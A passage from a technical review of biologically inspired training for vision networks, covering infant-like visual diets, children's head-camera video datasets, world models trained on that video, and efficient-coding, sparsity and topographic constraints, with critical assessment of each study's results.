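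DVD-P, which keeps its accuracy on ordinary images, was no better than the best vision transformer. The large gain appeared in the version that gives up accuracy to rely more on shape. Squinting often helps people see hidden pictures, and a network that relies on coarse structure may benefit for the same reason.

The comparison with Gemini and other chat models is less informative. Lu and colleagues write that they prompted these models to look for the shape, but in the prompt they published, they only ask for the best ImageNet label. A model that answers "village" to a picture of a village has followed that instruction. The chat models tested, which included GPT-4o, are also several generations old now.

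### Damaged images and adversarial attacks

Lu and colleagues tested DVD-B on 16 kinds of image damage. When the damage was severe, it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on quality problems such as compression and missing pixels. On blurred faces and objects, its accuracy declined at about the same rate as that of 20 human participants. DVD-B had trained on strongly blurred images, but its training did not add noise or rain, so the gains on those are better evidence of generalisation than the gains on blur.

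The networks also became more robust to adversarial attacks, with accuracy under projected gradient descent rising from 11% to 39%. However, the strongest version of this attack changed each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a quarter of one brightness level and about a thirtieth of the usual limit. As with the V1 front ends, this result does not establish that DVD would protect a network from a serious attack.

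Adversarial training protected better than DVD-B against attacks that use the network's gradients. DVD-B did better on most kinds of ordinary image damage and was about twice as accurate under heavy impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. It also took less than a quarter of the training time. But adversarial training is a weak baseline for ordinary damage, and an augmentation method such as PRIME, which did far better on ImageNet-C, would be a stronger one.

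### Why contrast matters more than blur

To find out which part of the diet was responsible, Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of the three changes.

| Changes that followed the infant timetable | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast alone accounted for about three quarters of the gain. Blur, the main interest of earlier studies, accounted for little of it. Contrast also contributed most to robustness. Blur and colour helped with some blurred and compressed images, but barely with noise or weather. Each combination had only one training run, but the difference between 0.41 and 0.73 is large.

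Lu and colleagues explain that blur removes all fine detail, however strong, and keeps all coarse patterns, however faint. The contrast threshold instead keeps strong patterns, which tend to mark the outlines of objects, and removes faint ones, which tend to be texture. A gradual cut-off gave similar results, as did a threshold with a separate sensitivity for each width of stripe.

Blur may still matter. In most photographs, fine detail is much weaker than coarse structure, so the contrast threshold also removes a lot of fine detail. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so the network trained with the contrast threshold alone saw heavily altered images for longer. Lu and colleagues mention this longer exposure as a possible reason for the greater effect of contrast. Their experiment does not separate the effect of the kind of alteration from the effect of its duration.

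### What the order adds

All three changes are also ordinary forms of data augmentation, or close to them, so the order matters only if a network does better with the infant sequence than with the same changes in random order.

Lu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the timetable for DVD-B. The shuffled network made fewer shape choices and more texture choices in the middle and later stages of training, and its shape bias stayed lower after the first 20 simulated months. They trained each version three times, so the difference is unlikely to come from one lucky run. But the test covered only the cue-conflict pictures, so it doesn't show whether the gains in robustness depend on the order. Shuffling the timetable also differs from normal augmentation, which gives each image in a batch its own random alteration.

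Cai and colleagues made that more direct comparison in a separate study. They trained networks without labels on videos that circle single objects from ten categories. The images became more colourful and less blurred over five stages, and the full method also included a temporal slowness objective. In the shuffled control, each batch contained a random mixture of images from all five stages. The table gives the mean corruption error (mCE) for colour alone, where lower is better.

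| Colour in the training images | mCE |
|---|---|
| Full colour throughout | 90.8% |
| From colour to nearly grey | 94.1% |
| Random mixture | 87.3% |
| From nearly grey to colour | 84.8% |

The random mixture scored 3.5 points higher than full colour, and the infant order added another 2.5. Augmentation therefore explains more than half of the six-point gain. The reverse order did worse than no alteration, perhaps because the network finished training on nearly grey images.

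In these networks, the temperature τ in the training loss also fell in stages as the colour increased, which might have contributed to the infant order's advantage. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the infant order also beat its controls in networks trained with DINO at a fixed temperature. In DINO, one network learns to match a slowly changing copy of itself.

The order of the stages seems to matter more than matching the infant timetable. When Cai and colleagues made the stages equally long, instead of making the early ones longer, accuracy on clean images fell by 0.2 points for colour, 0.4 for blur and 2.0 for the full method. This fits Vogelsang and colleagues' finding that gradual and sudden changes worked about equally well.

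### A short infancy before ordinary training

Cai and colleagues also used the infant sequence as a warm-up for the first 30% of training, then used standard augmentation for the rest. The training set was about 35,000 frames from a camera on one child's head. They tested each network with a linear probe on 15 ImageNet categories, with and without common corruptions.

| Network | Clean accuracy, infant order | Clean accuracy, standard | mCE, infant order | mCE, shuffled | mCE, standard |
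|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, SimCLR | 74.6% | 75.2% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.3% |
| ViT, SimCLR | 63.7% | 63.2% | 71.5% | 80.2% | 77.0% |
| ResNet, DINO | 75.9% | 74.9% | 66.7% | 89.6% | 77.4% |
| ViT, DINO | 66.1% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 77.5% | 70.2% |

Three of the four networks became more robust with the infant order, and clean accuracy changed by no more than two points. The standard networks were trained with full data augmentation, which makes them a stronger baseline than networks trained on unaltered images. But they did not have the slowness objective, which improved robustness by itself in the experiments with object videos. The shuffled networks are a better control for order, but Cai and colleagues describe the second phase of these networks as standard training and don't mention the slowness objective, which the infant version keeps. If the shuffled networks lacked it, they differed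 from the infant version in more than order.

The evidence on shape is mixed. The models were tested on plain black silhouettes from three categories, where chance accuracy is 33%. Compared with standard training, the infant order lowered the SimCLR ResNet's accuracy from 54.4% to 41.1% but raised the DINO ViT's from 51.1% to 62.2%.

The results on depth were more consistent. All four networks improved by 2.8 to 8.1 points over standard training at judging which of two objects in a rendered scene was closer. Cai and colleagues also compared a network with infants who refuse to crawl over an apparent drop. The network trained in the infant order answered correctly for all three pictures of the drop and the one trained in a shuffled order did not, but random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

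Cai and colleagues published their study at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, in June 2026, a month after Lu and colleagues presented theirs at the annual meeting of the Vision Sciences Society. Both studies provide evidence that training in developmental order helps, but Cai and colleagues did not simulate the development of contrast sensitivity, the change that mattered most in DVD, so their study does not replicate that result.

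### Better use of the same images

Neither study measured how accuracy changes with the number of training images when the categories are held fixed. The closest comparison is between Lu and colleagues' two collections, where DVD-P roughly matched ordinary training on 280,000 images and beat it by two points on 1.5 million. A method that reduced the need for data would usually show its largest advantage on the smaller set. But the smaller set also had only 112 categories, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

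Lu and colleagues call their method "resource-efficient" because DVD networks have a higher shape bias than models trained on far more images. The networks need less data to reach a given shape bias, but this advantage does not carry over to accuracy. At a fixed number of images, DVD-P may improve accuracy slightly, while DVD-B reduces accuracy and improves robustness.

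## Learning from a child's view of the world

Lu and colleagues changed how photographs looked as training went on, but infants don't learn from photo collections. Other researchers train networks on what children see, using recordings from small cameras worn on the children's heads. Their work tests the assumption that brains need far less visual data than machines do.

### How much a child has seen by the age of five

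The size of a child's "training set" depends on what counts as one image. By their fifth birthday, a child who is awake for an average of 12 hours a day has been awake for about 21,900 hours, or 79 million seconds.

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) based their estimates in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* on fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point. They used data on children looking at pictures to estimate a rate of 2.56 fixations per second for four- to six-year-olds. They also tried counting one image every second, every eight seconds or every minute, because the view often hardly changes between fixations. The table applies these rates, and a video camera's rate, to the 79 million seconds.

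| What counts as one image | Images by age five |
|---|---|
| Every frame of a camera recording 30 per second | 2.4 billion |
| Every fixation | 202 million |
| Every second | 79 million |
| Every eight seconds | 9.9 million |
| Every minute | 1.3 million |

The smallest total is about the size of ImageNet, and the largest is 1,800 times bigger.

Video frames are not independent examples. If a child looks at a cup for ten seconds, a camera records 300 frames, but a model may learn little more about cups in general from them than from one photograph. Toddlers also see a few objects very often, whereas a photo collection shows thousands of different cups once each. This repetition may be useful, because many views of one cup show how its appearance can change while the object stays the same. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) proposes that infants' repeated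 experience of individual objects helps them generalise.

Huber and colleagues used their counts to ask whether people recognise damaged images well simply because they have seen so much. They tested 146 children aged 4 to 15, and a group of adults, on noisy and distorted photographs from 16 categories. As the damage increased, even the youngest group lost about the same share of its accuracy as adults did. The youngest children scored lower overall, largely because they did badly on particular categories. For example, they recognised 36% of undamaged clocks, while adults recognised 97%.

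The most robust network in the study, SWAG, was nearly as robust as the 13- to 15-year-olds, but it processed 7.2 billion images in training. By the highest estimate, the teenagers had made 779 million fixations, about a ninth as many. Another network, BiT-M, was about as robust as a child of six or seven after training on 14 million different photographs. If we count one image every eight seconds, a child of six and a half has seen about 13 million. The size of the child's advantage therefore depends on how images are counted.

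Extrapolations from networks trained on video are even less stable. In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan (2021) estimated that the methods of the time would typically need between a million and a billion years of natural visual experience to match people on ImageNet. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023) estimated 20,000 hours, which is as much visual experience as a child has by about four and a half. The new estimate assumed a larger network, sharper images and more video. It was also an extrapolation, because the experiments used at most 5,000 hours of video and a network a quarter of the proposed size.

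### Does evolution count as training?

All these counts start at birth. If evolution is an outer loop of training, as Zador argues, the counts leave out the experience of the child's ancestors. But that experience can't sensibly be added to the total, because the images an ancestor saw did not enter the genome. Natural selection acted only on which individuals had offspring, so a lifetime of seeing changed the genome far less than the same images would change a network's weights.

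The size of the genome alone does not rule out a child inheriting a fair amount of visual knowledge. The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, but a trained vision network is much smaller than a brain. A ViT with 85 million weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 1.4 billion bits, compared with about 6 billion for the whole genome. However, the genome also has to specify the rest of the body, and nothing suggests that it stores anything like a list of weights.

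Artificial networks also have an outer loop, because engineers spent years choosing architectures and training methods by how well they performed on ImageNet and similar datasets. Even a network that starts from random weights benefits from those choices, so a comparison that counts evolution as part of the child's training should also count this engineering as part of the network's.

Some preparation may also happen in the womb. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) explores this possibility with artificial networks.

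### SAYCam and BabyView

Most experiments on child-like learning use one of two collections of head-camera video. SAYCam follows three children, known as S, A and Y. According to *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), the children wore cameras for one or two hours a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months, producing roughly 500 hours of video in total. BabyView is newer and larger, with 868 hours from 34 children in its 2025 release. Most of the children were between five months and three years old, and about 100 of the hours come from a preschool. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) explains that the BabyView camera records clearer sound than earlier ones, and that its taller field of view is more likely to capture what people are talking about.

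A head camera does not show exactly where a child is looking, but children, like adults, tend to turn their heads and eyes together. About 80% of their gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture.

Both collections are small samples of childhood. At 12 waking hours a day, a child has been awake for about 11,000 hours by the age of two and a half. The video from S covers less than 2% of that, so a network trained on it has far less data than the child had. But the recordings are spread over two years, so they show more places and events than the same number of consecutive hours would.

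### Generic networks trained on one child's video

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks without labels on SAYCam, using each child's video separately and then all three children's together. They froze the trained networks and tested them on nine tasks, including recognising objects and places and marking which pixels belong to an object. The table gives average performance as a percentage of what the same ViT achieved when trained without labels on all of ImageNet.

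| Training data | Average relative performance |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet (1.28 million photographs) | 100% |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5% |
| All three SAYCam children (472 hours) | 70.2% |
| Child S (194 hours) | 69.7% |
| 10% of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| Child A (141 hours) | 66.5% |
| 200 hours from adults' head cameras | 65.6% |
| Child Y (137 hours) | 64.5% |
| No training | 18.6% |

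The network trained on S's video learned useful categories before it received any labels. Its average responses to dogs, birds, vehicles and musical instruments formed separate clusters. However, it was more sensitive to background than the ImageNet network, probably because a child sees the same objects in the same few rooms. In a related experiment, networks had to fill in the bottom half of a picture from the top half. One trained on S's video usually continued colours and rough outlines correctly but could not draw convincing legs on a dog.

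These results count against the need for a brain-like architecture. The ViT began with no information about which patches were neighbours, since even its position embeddings were initialised randomly. Orhan and Lake also trained a CNN, which did about as well as the larger ViTs. None of the networks had a built-in concept of an object, an imitation of V1 or feedback connections, yet they learned about as well from one child's video as from 128,000 photographs.

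But those 128,000 photographs were equivalent to about 3.5 million video frames, or 27 frames per photograph. Adding the other two children's video more than doubled the data but barely improved the average. The ratio is probably this high in part because the photographs resemble several of the test sets. Another likely reason is that a child's surroundings vary little.

The training method also contained assumptions about vision. It taught the network to respond similarly to cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of the same frame, so the network did not have to discover that these changes do not alter an object's identity. Most of the tests used linear probes, which need labelled images. The ImageNet test used labels for all 1.28 million training photographs, and no child receives that many labels. The experiment shows how useful the features are once labels are available, but does not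 measure how many labels a child-like learner would need.

Orhan and Lake leave open whether more video would close the remaining 30% gap or whether the network needs a stronger bias towards objects. The next study kept the generic architecture but changed what the network had to predict.

### The Zero-shot World Model

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a standard ViT on pairs of video frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. The Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) divides each frame into 1,024 small patches. It receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the patches from the second, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. Training minimises the average of

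‖f₂ − Ψ(f₁, m)‖²,

where f₁ and f₂ are the two frames, m is the set of revealed patches and Ψ is the network.

Suppose a child pushes a mug to the right. The first frame shows what the mug looks like, and a few patches of the second show where it went. To predict the whole second frame, the network has to combine the two, so it learns to treat appearance and motion separately. Revealing 1% of the second frame's patches reduced the error on the hidden patches by 65%, and revealing 10% reduced it by 90%.

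After training, the researchers get answers from ZWM by changing its input slightly and comparing the two predictions.

- **Motion:** They add a white dot to one point in the first frame and find where the dot appears in the predicted second frame. If it moves from position 100 to position 112, that point has moved 12 pixels.
- **Depth:** They do the same with simultaneous pictures from a left and a right camera. Nearer points shift more between the two views.
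- **Objects:** They move one patch of a still picture, hold the corners in place to indicate that the camera is still, and ask the network to predict the result. The pixels that move along with the patch belong to the same object.
- **Simple physics:** They reveal where a hand has moved and check whether the network predicts what happens to the objects it touches.

Aw and colleagues call this "zero-shot" because the network receives no labels or examples for any of these tasks, though the researchers supply the procedure for each one.

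### Results from 868 and 132 hours of video

The table compares ZWM with two other self-supervised models retrained on the same 868 hours of BabyView. DINOv3 learns to respond consistently to different views of one image. V-JEPA2 predicts a network's internal description of hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels. The motion score is the share of points placed correctly, averaged over five levels of strictness. The object score measures how much the predicted region overlaps the true one, and 1 is a perfect match.

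| Model and training | Motion | Depth | Objects | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZWM, BabyView | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.50 | 94% |
| DINOv3, BabyView | 34.9% | 72.8% | 0.48 | not tested |
| V-JEPA2, BabyView | 21.5% | 68.0% | 0.37 | 37% |
| ZWM, 7,000 hours of varied video | 71.3% | 98.1% | 0.52 | 98% |
| Best specialised model trained with labels | 62.5% | 100% | 0.62 | none |

ZWM nearly matched the best specialised two-frame model at judging motion after training on about three months' worth of a child's waking experience. Its lead over DINOv3 on objects is much less secure, because DINOv3's score rose to 0.52, slightly above ZWM's, when it was given sharper images. The depth test used only 103 pairs of points, and the physics scores of ZWM and V-JEPA2 are not directly comparable because, unlike ZWM, V-JEPA2 does not predict pixels.

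Aw and colleagues then trained ZWM on 132 hours from one child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. It performed similarly to the 868-hour version on most tasks, even when trained on the recordings only once and in order of the child's age. Networks trained this way often forget what they learned first. They retrained DINOv3 and V-JEPA2 only on the full 868 hours, so the results cannot show whether ZWM's lead grows with less data.

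More varied video still helped, especially for a larger version of ZWM with a billion parameters. Its object score was 0.50 after training on BabyView and 0.61 after training on the 7,000-hour collection.

### Where ZWM's gain comes from

ZWM's architecture is a standard ViT, so it cannot explain the model's results. Aw and colleagues tested the two other possible explanations, the training objective and the readout method. To test the objective, they trained the same network on the same video but hid 90% of both frames, so the first frame no longer gave a full view of the scene. To test the readout, they replaced it with the simpler one they used for DINOv3, which matches patches with the most similar internal representations.

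| Training objective and readout | Motion | Depth | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frame visible, small changes to the input | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.50 |
| First frame visible, matching patches | 52.6% | 87.2% | 0.42 |
| Both frames mostly hidden, small changes to the input | 54.2% | 71.8% | 0.48 |
| Both frames mostly hidden, matching patches | 34.4% | 69.5% | 0.38 |

The objective affected performance on depth more than the readout did, but the readout had the larger effect on objects. Even with the simpler readout, ZWM beat the retrained DINOv3 on motion and depth but did worse on objects.

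ZWM still has an inductive bias in its objective and readout. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have supplied the equivalent of the readout procedures as fixed circuits, small enough for the genome to encode, while children learn the content from experience. The experiments do not test this proposal. The result for engineers is that a well-chosen prediction task improved what a network learned from a fixed amount of video without changing its architecture.

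The tests leave out abilities that matter for comparing ZWM with children or with other models. They do not cover naming or categorising objects, so there is no ImageNet accuracy to compare with Orhan and Lake's. They also do not cover object permanence, the knowledge that a hidden object still exists, because ZWM processes only two frames and has no memory beyond them. Aw and colleagues found sensible predictions in 12 scenes with light and heavy objects, but they describe this as preliminary. ZWM makes a single prediction, which becomes blurry when several outcomes are possible. No child has taken the same tests, so the claim that ZWM learns as efficiently as children rests on comparisons with other machines.

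### Newborn chicks and networks in the same chamber

Researchers can record only a small part of what a child sees, but they can control what a newborn chick sees much more tightly. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, used results from chicks that had hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that rotated through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first object they see, so in the second week the experimenters showed this object from a new range of angles on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object at all 11 new ranges of angles. The task is hard because a new angle could change the image more than a new object did.

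Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 images from a simulated animal moving around. They trained ViTs on these images with a temporal slowness objective that covered 300 milliseconds at a time, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two objects apart. When the classifier learned from 11 ranges of angles and had to recognise the objects from the twelfth, all but the smallest ViT matched or beat the chicks. When it learned from only one range, the ViTs did about as well as the chicks.

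CNNs trained with the same objective did 7.3% better than these ViTs. That fits the earlier evidence that local shared filters help when data are limited, although Pandey and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The ViTs still succeeded without the CNN's spatial bias, and larger ViTs did not need more images than smaller ones.

If a newborn chick takes in ten images a second for half the day, it sees about 430,000 on its first day. At that rate, the 80,000 training images correspond to a little over two hours of visual experience, though the network went through them 100 times.

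The comparison is less equal than it appears because the classifier learned from 11,000 labelled images of both objects, whereas the chicks had never seen the second object and received no labels. Pandey and colleagues also tried a version without labels. It scored above chance, which is a weaker result than matching the chicks. The experiment shows that a generic network can see one object from a limited range of angles and learn features that work from other angles, but not that the network and the chick need the same amount of experience.

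### Learning words from the same video

Children also connect what they see with what they hear, and current networks do much worse at this. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for models trained only on BabyView's video and speech. A model has to match words or sentences with pictures in more than 3,700 trials, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The test uses only words that occur in the model's training data.

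Lin and colleagues trained two kinds of model on four collections of roughly similar size. One learned to match pictures with text, as CLIP does, and the other to generate text from pictures. For each collection, they also measured how much better real pairs of pictures and text matched than shuffled pairs, on a scale from 0 (no better) to 1 (the two sets of pairs are completely distinct).

| Training data | Fit between pictures and words | Matching model | Generating model |
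|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.01 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.02 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.92 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models trained on BabyView learned almost nothing that the test could detect, while CLIP, trained on a vast collection from the web, scored 78.8%. Training on pictures and words together also made the vision part of the BabyView models worse at recognising objects.

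A parent may talk about dinner while the child looks at a shoe, whereas a caption describes its photograph. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of such mismatches by shuffling photo captions. With all the captions shuffled, the matching model fell to chance, but with three quarters shuffled it still scored 61.2%, higher than with all of BabyView's speech. The number of mismatches is probably not the only problem, because BabyView's utterances average only five words and many may never refer to anything in the picture.

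Lin and colleagues suggest that models need to connect speech with things seen a few moments earlier or later, and to use cues such as pointing and a speaker's gaze. They did not test these additions.

Earlier experiments had been more encouraging. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported that a network could learn links between words and objects from 61 hours of S's video and speech. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Lake repeated this with automatic transcripts for all three SAYCam children and found that each child's recordings supported some word learning. In their test, the network had to pick the right picture out of four, all from the children's own videos. The 2024 network did well on that kind of test but only modestly on pictures from elsewhere. Out-of-distribution generalisation may therefore explain much of the difference from EgoBabyVLM,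 because a network can learn to match "ball" to the balls in one child's videos without recognising balls in general.

EgoBabyVLM also gives its models less experience than a toddler has. Its 863 hours of video amount to about ten weeks at 12 waking hours a day, and infants do not understand nouns at that age. The near-chance scores show that current methods extract little language from this video, but a fair comparison of sample efficiency would need as many hours of video as a child has been awake by the time they begin to understand words.

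## Efficient coding, sparse activity and wiring limits

Brains work within physical limits that largely don't apply to computers. Neurons use energy to fire, long connections take up space, and a skull has room for a limited number of cells. In 1961 Horace Barlow proposed the theory of efficient coding, which holds that sensory neurons convey as much information as they can about natural scenes within such limits. Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave the theory influential support in 1996 with an algorithm designed to describe patches of natural photographs using as few active units as possible. It learned filters that resembled V1's simple cells.

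Limits on activity and wiring might also help a network generalise. A network with few active units or few connections cannot store every detail of its training images, so it may have to rely on patterns that many images share. But a limit can remove information that a task needs. Animals may also have these limits only because energy and space are scarce.

### Principal components, one layer at a time

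Most models of efficient coding stop at the retina or V1. In May 2026 Passi and colleagues extended the idea to a network with 11 layers. Each layer processes its input in three steps:

- **Filtering:** nine fixed wavelet filters process every channel. Eight respond to edges at different orientations, and the ninth keeps coarse structure.
- **Rectification:** the layer keeps the strength of each oriented response and discards its sign.
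- **Compression:** learned weights mix the channels at each position into a smaller number of channels.

A colour image has three channels, so the first layer's filters produce 27. The second layer's filters turn those 27 into 243, which the learned weights compress to 64.

The network learns only the mixing weights, using principal component analysis (PCA). For each training image, the procedure averages every channel's response over the whole picture, which gives a list of numbers a. It then calculates the covariance matrix

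C = average of (a − ā)(a − ā)ᵀ,

where ā is the mean over all images, and finds the directions v (of length 1, at right angles to each other) with the largest variance, vᵀCv. These directions become the layer's weights. Suppose two channels each have a variance of 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.9. Their sum, scaled to length 1, has a variance of 1.9, and their difference has a variance of 0.1. Keeping only the sum halves the number of channels and preserves 95% of the variance. The procedure then moves on to the next layer. It needs no labels and no backpropagation.

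PCA's inductive bias is that the features worth keeping are those that vary most across natural images. Passi and colleagues take this idea from a 2014 theory by Ann Hermundstad and colleagues about the later stages of sensory processing. Unlike Olshausen and Field's version, PCA does not limit how many units are active. Its bias also won't suit every task, since two bird species may differ only in a small patch of colour that contributes little to the total variance.

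### What the network learns from 10,000 images

Passi and colleagues first tested whether people could recognise what the last layer's channels respond to. Participants saw 24 images from one extreme of a channel's responses and chose which of two other groups of images was more similar. One group came from the same extreme and the other from the opposite extreme, so chance accuracy was 50%.

People chose correctly 87% of the time when the network had learned by PCA from 10,000 unlabelled images, compared with 68% when it was untrained and 96% when it was trained on a million labelled images. The score was 60% when only the last layer used PCA and the others were random, so the features also depend on learning in the earlier layers. The test shows that the channels group images in ways people can recognise, but it doesn't show that the network can distinguish categories such as dogs and cats.

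The network still needs labels for that. The researchers therefore used the PCA weights as a starting point for supervised training, and compared this hybrid with the same network trained from random weights. They first measured brain alignment, using brain scans of people looking at photographs. With 1,000 training images, one for each ImageNet category, the hybrid predicted activity in the ventral stream substantially better, especially from its later layers. With 10,000 images, the two networks did about equally well.

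The hybrid also learned categories faster, reaching any given accuracy on miniImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, after fewer training steps. Freezing its first five layers after PCA barely lowered its accuracy, while freezing five random layers lowered it a lot. Shuffling the PCA weights removed the advantage, so the advantage came from the learned features, not the general size of the weights.

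These curves count repeat presentations of an image, so they measure training speed more than sample efficiency. The hybrid had also been trained on 10,000 additional unlabelled photographs. Passi and colleagues included these photographs in the count, but the hybrid still had a more varied set of images to learn from.

A separate experiment avoids both problems. The researchers trained the networks on 10 to 100 categories with 10 to 100 images each, and the hybrid used the same images for PCA and supervised training. The hybrid was more accurate in every combination. Its lead was large with few categories and shrank as the number grew.

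The advantage therefore looks more like Model A's head start in the earlier learning-curve example than Model C's fixed reduction in the data needed. The likely reason is that the PCA stage soon gains little from more data, while supervised training keeps improving. In preliminary tests, PCA on 50,000 or 100,000 images predicted brain activity about as well as PCA on 10,000. The evidence for a shrinking advantage is still thin, because the alignment test used only two dataset sizes and adding categories also makes the classification task harder.

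The comparison also does not show whether efficient coding is better than other ways to learn from unlabelled images. Researchers were already pretraining networks layer by layer in 2006, and they largely stopped once labelled datasets grew and ordinary training improved. A stronger test would train a modern self-supervised method on the same few thousand images and compare it with PCA.

### Keeping only the strongest responses

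Sparse coding means that each image activates only a small share of the units. *A neuromorphic model of the insect visual system for natural image processing* (Hines, Nordström and Barron, 2026) explains that this keeps the codes for different objects from overlapping and so interfering with each other. Its model of an insect's brain activates about 5% of its 1,024 output units, or 51, for each image. Two random sets of 51 units would share only two or three on average, compared with 256 for two random sets of 512. The model did better than a baseline of shrunken images in a simulated navigation task, but that baseline is too weak to show that sparseness was the reason.

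Li, Li and colleagues (2023) tested sparse activity more directly in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*. They started from recordings in which only four to six of about 1,000 neurons in macaque V1 responded strongly to any one natural image. They imitated this with a Top-K rule, which keeps the strongest responses in each channel and sets the rest to zero.

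They first added the rule to AlexNet and VGG16 without retraining them. Keeping the top 10% or 20% of responses gave the networks a shape bias as high as that of leading vision transformers. This is weak evidence of better shape recognition, since damaging a network can also raise its shape bias.

Their training experiment is more convincing because it reports accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of two sets of ten ImageNet classes, and tested it on ordinary photographs and on versions repainted in unrelated styles.

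| Responses kept in one layer | Photographs, set 1 | Repainted, set 1 | Photographs, set 2 | Repainted, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.8% | 49.3% | 81.3% | 52.4% |
| Strongest 20% | 89.4% | 55.4% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| Strongest 20%, all set to their average | 84.9% | 56.8% | 75.5% | 53.1% |

With the Top-K rule, accuracy rose by six to seven points on repainted images and by about two on photographs, so most of the gain is in generalisation to new styles. The variant in the last row keeps the positions of the strong responses but discards their strengths. It did at least as well as the ordinary network on repainted images, which suggests that much of the useful information lies in where a feature appears. However, it lost three to six points on photographs.

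The rule is only loosely biological, because it leaves a fifth of the positions in every channel active, while in V1 nearly all neurons respond weakly to a given image. Li and colleagues also chose classes with distinctive shapes, which favours a method meant to emphasise shape. A comparison with training on stylised images would have been informative, since Mummadi and colleagues found that this kind of augmentation made CNNs more robust.

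Sparse activity also helped a network learn to generate images from few examples. With 100 training images per category, the Top-K rule lowered a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images by 9% to 21%. Li and colleagues tested only one training set size, so their results don't show how the benefit changes with more data.

A newer test found a much smaller effect. Wang (2026), in *Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes*, trained a CNN on CIFAR-10 while gradually limiting the share of units that could be active. Whenever training accuracy fell too far, Wang reset the limit to 100% and began lowering it again. The best accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 86.9% for the same network without the limit.

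Wang trained each version once and reported its best test accuracy at any point in training, so a difference of about one percentage point could be luck. The best results came after the limit had relaxed to allow fairly high activity, so any benefit seems to come from alternating between sparse and dense activity. Wang left out data augmentation to isolate the effect. Similar networks reach about 95% with ordinary cropping, flipping and a penalty on large weights, so these standard methods have a far larger effect than the sparse phases.

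Making input sparse can also do harm if it removes the wrong information. Stracke and colleagues trained street-scene models on inputs with 40% to 90% of the values removed. Accuracy held with up to about 60% removed, but only if they had first converted the images to local contrast. Contrast signals therefore contain a lot of redundancy. Removing it could save computation, but this result doesn't show that it improves generalisation.

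### Networks that cannot memorise noise

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that a CNN can memorise arbitrary labels for 50,000 images of random pixels, which people cannot do. The images contain no pattern that predicts the labels, so the network must store something about each one. If this capacity also lets networks memorise accidental details of photographs, reducing it might improve generalisation.

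Tsvetkov, Malhotra and colleagues (2020), in *Adding biological constraints to deep neural networks reduces their capacity*, tested three limits on small CNNs. They added random noise to the units' activity, cut the number of filters in the first layer (from 96 to 2 in one network), or capped the units' output at 1. Only noise was effective by itself, and enough of it reduced accuracy on the random training images to chance while reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs only slightly. The noisy networks could still learn some random images from smaller sets, which supports the explanation that noise limits how much a network can store.

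But this did not make the networks reliably better at generalising. On photographs with added noise or random black and white pixels, the best network with standard units was the one without internal noise. Networks with bounded units improved slightly in some conditions. Tsvetkov, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *The role of capacity constraints in Convolutional Neural Networks*, again found little benefit on out-of-distribution images. They also confirmed that people learn very little from random images, even when there are only a few.

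Limiting capacity therefore made the networks more like people in what they failed to learn, but not much better at recognising damaged photographs. Noise did make the VOneNets somewhat more robust, but they added it to fixed V1-like filters, so its effect may depend on where in the network it enters.

### Neighbouring units with similar features

In the visual cortex, neurons that respond to similar features tend to lie close together. Neighbouring V1 cells respond most strongly to similar orientations, and higher areas have clusters that respond to faces, bodies or places. This arrangement, called topography, may keep connections short and save energy. An ordinary CNN has no equivalent, because the order of its channels is arbitrary and every position has the same filters.

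Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, built a network with topography in every layer. (Lu also led the research on the developmental visual diet.) They arranged each layer's units on a flat sheet and gave every unit its own small filter. Training then minimised

L = L_class + α · L_smooth,

where L_class measures classification errors, L_smooth measures how much the weights of neighbouring units differ, and α sets the strength of the smoothness constraint. The network developed smooth maps of orientation in its first layer and clusters for faces, tools and places in its last.

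The researchers compared it with a CNN and with a locally connected network, which is the same design with α set to zero. They trained five networks of each kind on ecoset. They also tested 30 people, who saw objects for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions on a screen. The last column shows the correlation between each network's accuracy across the positions and people's. Variation between people limits this correlation to about 0.87.

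| Network | Accuracy | Estimated energy use | Match to people |
|---|---|---|---|
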